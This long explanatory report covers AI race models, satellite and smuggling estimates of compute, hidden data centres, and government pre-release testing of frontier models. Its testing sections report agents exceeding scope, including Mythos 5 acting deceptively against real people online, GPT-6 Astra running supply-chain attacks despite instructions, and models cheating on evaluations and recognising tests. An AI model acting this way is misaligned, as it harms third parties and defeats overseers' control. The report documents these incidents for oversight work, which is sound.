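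Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The teams happen to have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. At that safety level, giving up a little more safety raises the chance of winning by just enough to offset the greater chance of disaster.

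If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability. If a team with capability *c* and safety level *s* expects its rival to do this, its probability of winning is 2(*c* − *s*). Its expected payoff is 2(*c* − *s*)*s*, which is greatest when *s* = *c*/2. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.45, so the risk is 55%.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team abandons all precautions and scores 0.8. To stay ahead, the stronger team can adopt a safety level of at most 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%.

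If the weaker team has a capability of 0.2 instead, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.7 with public information and still win, so the risk falls to 30%. In this model, information raises the risk when it reveals a close race and lowers it when it reveals a wide gap. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 50% with no information and about 67% with either private or public information.

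Lower enmity lets the leader be safer. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the leader can keep a safety level of up to 0.2, because the weaker team would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win recklessly.

The model assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a lead improves a team's odds by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities makes teams race less if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is.

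A simplified version, which is not their own equation, shows why. Suppose the odds start even and each 0.01 of advantage in score adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. With public capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the teams now choose safety levels of about 0.53 and 0.47, and the risk is about 50% instead of 90%. Abandoning all precautions for a small lead is no longer worthwhile. But a large lead protects people less than before. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the risk is about 39%, up from 30%, because the careless team sometimes wins anyway.

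The danger of publishing the gap between American and Chinese models therefore depends on what people think they are racing for. If both governments believe that the first country to build a superhuman AI will dominate the other, a headline about a 3% gap could do real harm. If they expect several countries to share the benefits, the same headline matters much less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that a smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. In its model, countries are also more willing to pause when neither is sure that anyone can build the technology.

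Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices were more closely related to their standing in the race than to the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. People playing a game may behave differently from a company's board, but the result suggests that exaggerated claims that a rival is catching up could encourage unsafe development.

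Developers have reason to monitor their rivals' conduct as well as their capability. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped too. When they can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up first. Better monitoring would help in that situation, and it would also help Anthropic, whose commitment to match competitors' safeguards applies only if it has strong evidence of what those safeguards are. Running a downloaded model on a rented server provides almost none of that evidence, because it cannot show what precautions the developer takes with its unreleased models.

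## Counting chips and data centres from outside

For outsiders, a developer's supply of chips is a better guide to what it is training now than tests of a downloaded model, which reveal little. Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of chips, and satellites can photograph the building, power supply and cooling equipment that so many chips need. Smuggled or deliberately hidden chips are much harder to count.

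### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then study satellite images of each site. A data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

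The cooling units also indicate how much power the site can use, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then makes two calculations:

- IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, is the capacity of one cooling unit times the number of units, divided by an allowance for heat from other equipment.
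- Total site power is IT power times an overhead factor, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

Permits can also show what a company plans to build. Data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings. But plans change, and some of the largest sites have much less backup power than their peak demand. Company statements are often the only source for who owns or rents the chips.

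Epoch AI reports that its estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare against, its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same cases. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

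The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that other researchers can check the formulas more easily than the reading of the images, which Epoch AI does not explain in detail.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. It is a good test of the method because several people have published figures for it. By 22 August 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre estimates, had counted 119 chillers, enough for about 200 MW of cooling. Epoch AI counted 121 about two weeks later and also estimated about 200 MW.

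In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW. A satellite image that Epoch AI published suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling, Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives an even lower IT power for that month, apparently because some of the cooling equipment was not yet in use:

| Date of estimate | IT power | Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
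| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The figure of 946 MW seems to come mainly from the company rather than from the images. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes clusters of 210 MW and 220 MW and an expansion of more than 400 MW. Epoch AI believes that these figures cover only the AI servers, and its standard allowance for other computing equipment is a factor of 1.14:

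(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

The satellite images helped Epoch AI date each phase and check that the expansion had taken place. The cooling equipment pointed to about 850 MW and the power supply to about 900 MW, both close to the filing's figure. The filing also deserves more trust than Musk's announcement because SpaceX can face legal action over false statements in an S-1.

By November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 as the largest, with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The two sites' estimates are only 10% apart, and errors of up to 40% are quite likely, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

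Three companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor. Satellite images cannot show how they divide the chips.

### From power to chips

Suppose that a data centre draws 100 MW at the meter. With an overhead factor of 1.2, about 83.3 MW reaches the computing equipment. If each chip and its share of the servers and networking needs 1.4 kW, which is about right for an H100, the site can run about 60,000 chips:

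100 MW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 59,500

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Original example | 59,500 |
| Overhead factor of 1.4 instead of 1.2 | 51,000 |
| 2.15 kW per chip, as at Colossus 2 | 38,800 |
| Only 80% of the power in use | 47,600 |
| True power 1.4 times lower (71 MW) | 42,500 |
| True power 1.4 times higher (140 MW) | 83,300 |

The type of chip matters most for judging the site's computing capacity. The Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 use more power than an H100, but each has about 2.5 times the computing capacity. The 38,800 chips would equal about 98,000 H100s, much more than the 59,500 in the original example.

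Power is a particularly poor guide to computing capacity when comparing countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power, 18% as much as Colossus 2. But Huawei's own chips do less computing per watt, so the site has only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and sites below 100 MW are harder to find.

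### Following smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives smugglers a reason to hide where chips go. The largest prosecution so far concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary, "Company-1", that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips.

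Part of the evidence is that the intermediary, Company-1, allegedly bought more servers than it could have stored or used. According to the indictment, most of them went to China through brokers. The indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China. That is about a fifth of the headline total. A court has yet to rule on the charges. US export officials had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, so the government knew of a possible problem before the public did.

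The evidence is firmer in a much smaller case. A plea deal in the prosecution of a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

Import figures show that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked the company's data centres, it found only about 86,000. Some of the roughly 50,000 missing chips could have been in storage or gone to other legal users, so Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

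Informants have revealed the most about how smugglers work. According to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee, reporters from the technology news site The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Sellers have reason to exaggerate their business to a reporter, but they can produce contracts and photographs of the chips.

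Physical inspections can be fooled. Allen cites a report that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other servers before an inspection. An electronic check could make this harder. The chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and the time it took to reply would limit how far away it could be. A chip that replied within 10 milliseconds would have to be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light.

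### How many chips were smuggled?

The published estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI has converted them to H100-equivalents:

| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

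Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles.

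The first method's estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. If investigators and journalists had identified 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, which may be a poor comparison. Its report gives the range as 10–80% in the text but 10–60% in a note.

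The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model of the resale market. Epoch AI's range may also be too narrow, because it comes from averaging two estimates that probably include some of the same chips. Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the estimates' errors are unrelated.

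More investigators would help reduce the uncertainty. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) blames it partly on a lack of resources at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export controls. The bureau's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms while its workload has grown.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, US export controls generally permit this, although providers must check customers against sanctions lists and some uses are prohibited. If Chinese customers rented the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, they might not be breaking any rules.

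The smuggling estimates leave out rented chips, so they understate how much foreign computing power Chinese developers have. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not who rents its chips, and the provider may know only the name of the subsidiary that pays. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore calls for rules requiring providers to verify their customers' identities. It argues that without such rules, the US government cannot know how China is using this computing power.

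### The reporting rule of 2023

For a short time, US companies had to give the federal government some of this information themselves. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, created two main duties:

- Developers had to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.
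- Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total capacity.

The order did not specify a numerical precision, so its cluster threshold was equivalent to either about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI uses to compare chips, or about 100,000 at 16-bit precision. A cluster just above the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum 8-bit speed, could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

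In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order has no obvious federal successor. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but does not require developers to say where their chips are. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, but the requirement covers models rather than clusters.

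Epoch AI can estimate much of what the cluster reports would have contained about large American sites, but it has no comparable way to tell from outside when a training run begins or how much computing power the run uses. The government therefore probably lost more information about training than about data centres through the repeal.

### Could a large project stay secret?

A hidden data centre is easier to spot the larger it is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how its appearance changes with size:

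| Capacity, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

The conclusion that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them relies on a single study. In that study, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

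Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Even a site at the low end of that range would be useful. For example, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 would take under 12 days on 10,000 of the chips DeepSeek used.

Other researchers disagree about how much the physical signs would reveal. Epoch AI has argued that the chillers a large site needs are hard to hide. But its methodology describes standard Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon is not trying to hide the buildings.

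Power records could also miss a large data centre, because a government might be able to power one without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, and they point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

A developer could also split the work among many small sites, or hide chips inside a known data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors check building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

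Several sources together are much more likely to find a project than any one of them. Suppose that satellites have a 30% chance of finding it, informants 40% and power records 20%. These figures are invented, since Koopmanschap and Barten offer no overall probability. If the three sources are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 66%

In practice, a project that hides well from one source probably hides well from the others. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless, and the three sources have a 60%, 80% and 40% chance of finding each one. The other half are so careful that no source finds them. Averaged over all projects, the three chances are still 30%, 40% and 20%, but the chance that at least one source finds a given project falls to about 48%. If the other two sources found only projects that informants would have exposed anyway,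 it would be 40%.

Concealment also lowers the individual chances. If it halves all three and they remain independent, the combined chance is about 39%.

Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies produce the specialised memory they need. If governments could follow every new chip to a monitored site, they would only need to search for chips sold earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the roughly 20 million chips produced so far may have no traceable owner. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The actual cluster would probably be much smaller, because a single owner is unlikely to hold all of those chips.

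### Can governments deter what they cannot see?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries will not let a rival gain a dominant lead in AI. It predicts that a government will disable a rival's threatening project before the rival can use the resulting AI as a weapon or lose control of it. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

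A government can only disable a project it has found. The strongest point in the proposal's favour is that frontier data centres are so large. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only 9% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If dominance requires the most computing power, rivals should be able to see the data centre being used to pursue it.

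That argument is weaker if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. A site small enough to hide could then become dangerous, and rivals would have to judge a project by its research, which satellite images don't show.

Even a government watching Colossus 2 could not tell whether a sudden burst of activity came from a dangerous training run or from Cursor's customers writing code. It might attack an ordinary business on suspicion, or act too late because it waited for better evidence.

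The chance of detection also affects whether the threat of sabotage deters secret projects. Suppose that detection always leads to successful sabotage. With a 66% chance of detection, a government would still gain on average from a secret project if success were worth more than about twice its loss from sabotage. At 39%, success would only need to be worth more than about 0.6 times that loss. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world would probably take the risk in either case.

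*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to military escalation. It also argues that deterrence is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

Companies now announce their largest data centres, describe them to investors and leave the chillers outside, because they have little to fear from being seen. If a rival government might attack those sites, their owners would have good reason to stop publishing the details, move the chips underground and divide them among smaller buildings. As governments took the threat of attack more seriously, today's methods would become less reliable for finding the data centres at risk.

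## Government testing of unreleased models

A government can find out what an unreleased model can do by testing it, if the developer allows this. UK AISI does this work in Britain, and CAISI, now called CAISSI, does it in the United States. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

### What the agreements provide

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to match CAISI's directives. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share models for national security testing before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

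UK AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to share access to models, and late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Testers usually work with a pre-release version of the model. UK AISI can also switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The test then shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the classifiers or stolen the model, rather than partly measuring how well the classifiers work.

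PYMNTS's summary of the announcement of the May agreements mentions neither a minimum testing period nor a government right to publish. UK AISI does publish its findings, though not always first. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September 2026 and posted its results on 28 September. The software security company Socket had already discussed them by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, presumably because OpenAI had included them in its launch documents. UK AISI published its results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks after that model's release. It had shared them with the prime minister shortly before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

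### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners, to find weaknesses in their own systems. Governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to establish how large an advance it was. UK AISI was well placed to do so because it had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*.

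The main test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack that runs from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network, and which UK AISI later used on Chinese models. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

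Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. Neither network had active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

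In May, UK AISI published results for a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. These results are compatible with true rates of about 26% to 88% for "The Last Ones" and about 7% to 65% for "Cooling Tower". The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

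Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version of Mythos, while some early benchmark results came from the weaker one. An official who relied on UK AISI's April figures would therefore have underestimated the model that companies were already using.

Even so, the tests gave officials information that Anthropic could not easily have provided, because a developer can't normally test a rival's model with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company had roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks.

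The institute could also compare Mythos Preview with a longer trend. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a separate set of short cyber tests, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is slightly less than threefold growth per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth per year.

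Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) could not determine by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

In July, UK AISI tested seven models on an existing simulated network and a new one. Its incident report disclosed that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers. Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, these agents did not have to break out of a closed environment.

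| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are poor estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and files online, and later agents found and reused them. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to wrongly believe that they could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

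UK AISI observed this conduct by accident while trying to measure skill. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute's technical report described the main sequence of actions by Mythos 5 as the institute's clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

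The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and an alert from general security monitoring revealed it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI had disclosed the incident by 5 August, when Willison (2026) quoted from the technical report. The institute detected and disclosed the activity much faster than OpenAI did in the Medicare case. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it admitted it had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It said it would build such monitoring, require staff to justify internet access each time, check its old tests for similar behaviour and arrange an outside review by METR.

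### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI drew on earlier incidents when it tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned behaviour in a simulation. It counted how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, against targets outside the scope of its task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

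Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the increase may mean only that Astra is a better hacker. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might also have taken that reply as permission. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, so the ambiguous reply can't fully explain its behaviour.

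Another set of figures seems to show the opposite. Socket reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, apparently OpenAI's own, monitors raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better than its predecessor in most work but worse in a difficult security exercise. Officials who had seen only the simulation results would have had little reason to ask about the security exercise.

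UK AISI's newest cyber test, "Zero Energy", is a simulated research company with much stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

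There are several reasons not to treat these results, published on 1 December, as a forecast of real attacks. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended, though no login credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security team, and one important Windows protection was off. UK AISI seems to have applied some of the lessons of July, as this time it kept the test disconnected from the internet and monitored the models' actions separately.

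Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice based on the results the same day. It told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take unmaintainable systems offline, but warned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026)). A developer could publish the same scores, but a national security agency can also tell hospitals and banks how to respond, and it has less commercial reason to exaggerate or understate the risk.

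### How access can fail

Access depends on the consent of the developer and apparently also of its government. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the report relied on two unnamed people, one of them a senior official. The Tribune also quotes a letter in which UK AISI said Anthropic had kept its Mythos 5.1 model within the United States. The letter confirms that UK AISI lacked access, but not why. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked testers abroad.

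On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had retained access to the most powerful models before release, and that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping that access had taken him several weeks of talks with the companies and the American government. If the Politico report is right, Britain could lose its access again whenever the American government sees an advantage in testing first.

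Time is also short, and better models can take longer to test. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on "Zero Energy" lasted 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about three weeks one after another. Running them simultaneously would take a few days, but people would still have to check what the agents did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a tester who looks only at the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. In UK AISI's July incident, for example, a score for the exercise would not have revealed the fake identities.

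Test results can go out of date before a model reaches the public. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards. A later version of Mythos Preview was more capable than the one in UK AISI's first report. A government would need to retest after each substantial change, or at least know that the developer had made one.

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because it could bias results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being graded, or attack targets more readily if it thinks they are fictional. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra simulation. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

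In an experiment reported in April 2026, UK AISI tested how much an agent could learn about its surroundings by placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on the institute's research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified UK AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The result suggests that a realistic task is not enough to disguise a test if the agent can identify the tester from the computer it runs on. A single demonstration doesn't show how often models recognise a test or change their behaviour as a result.

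High scores on hacking tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one. But models can still cheat, and UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

### CAISSI's leadership and independence

In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who leads the part of the department that oversees the centre, also became its acting director. The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, when the Associated Press published its investigation, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

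The centre has also stopped publishing its research. It was still releasing assessments of Chinese models in July, but in August Congress began asking why its public reports had stopped. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but outsiders cannot tell from that number what it found or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

Two unnamed former officials said CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. If the request was as recent as the officials suggest, it came after the centre had stopped publishing, so it probably did not cause the halt.

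Sources disagree about CAISI's budget. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, in a Project Syndicate commentary carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, give $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI. The figures may cover different years or count different funds. By either estimate, Britain spends roughly six to eight times as much, although nearly all the leading Western developers are American.

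Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that working more closely with the president's staff could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are plausible. The centre is a small office deep inside the Commerce Department and may struggle to persuade anyone to act on an alarming result, which the White House could bring directly to decision-makers. But staff would know which results were unwelcome because, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the president has called warnings about AI a hoax.

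UK AISI is also close to political leaders. It briefs the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and at the end of November it published a letter on the growing risks at his request (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). But it publishes much of its evidence, including its own mistakes with prompts, internet access and network settings. If a minister misrepresented its findings, other people could compare the claim with the published numbers. CAISSI's results no longer have that protection, which makes the White House's involvement more worrying.

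Some secrecy is reasonable in national security testing, since a detailed report could help an attacker or expose a developer's methods. CAISI could still name the models it tested and publish the type of test, the scores and the main limitations, as UK AISI does. It could also publish on a fixed schedule, so a missing report would be obvious.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both backed embedded evaluators in September 2026. The main result so far has been OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors. Apollo's team will have less access than Altman had pledged.

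Embedded evaluators could deal with some of the problems that government testers face. They could follow a model through training and internal use, notice when a new version was much stronger, and ask why nobody had acted on an alert. UK AISI has done related work from outside. In July it described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally, but it can't watch those systems all year.

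Evaluators embedded at one company cannot compare its models with a rival's unless the rival also gives them access. They have no public agency to turn their findings into advice, and the company can limit their access or end the arrangement. They would therefore work better alongside government testers than in place of them. For example, if their agreement allowed it, they could tell UK AISI or CAISI that the developer had produced a version worth retesting.

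Governments have shown interest but have not yet required anything. In September, leading American companies agreed in a voluntary White House accord to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as intended, but the administration has not said how it will monitor this commitment. In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, discussed auditors who would report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A board could suppress an embarrassing report unless officials had a right to see it.

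In Britain, Burnham has called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and has offered UK AISI's help. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the government's October plans for AI security contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

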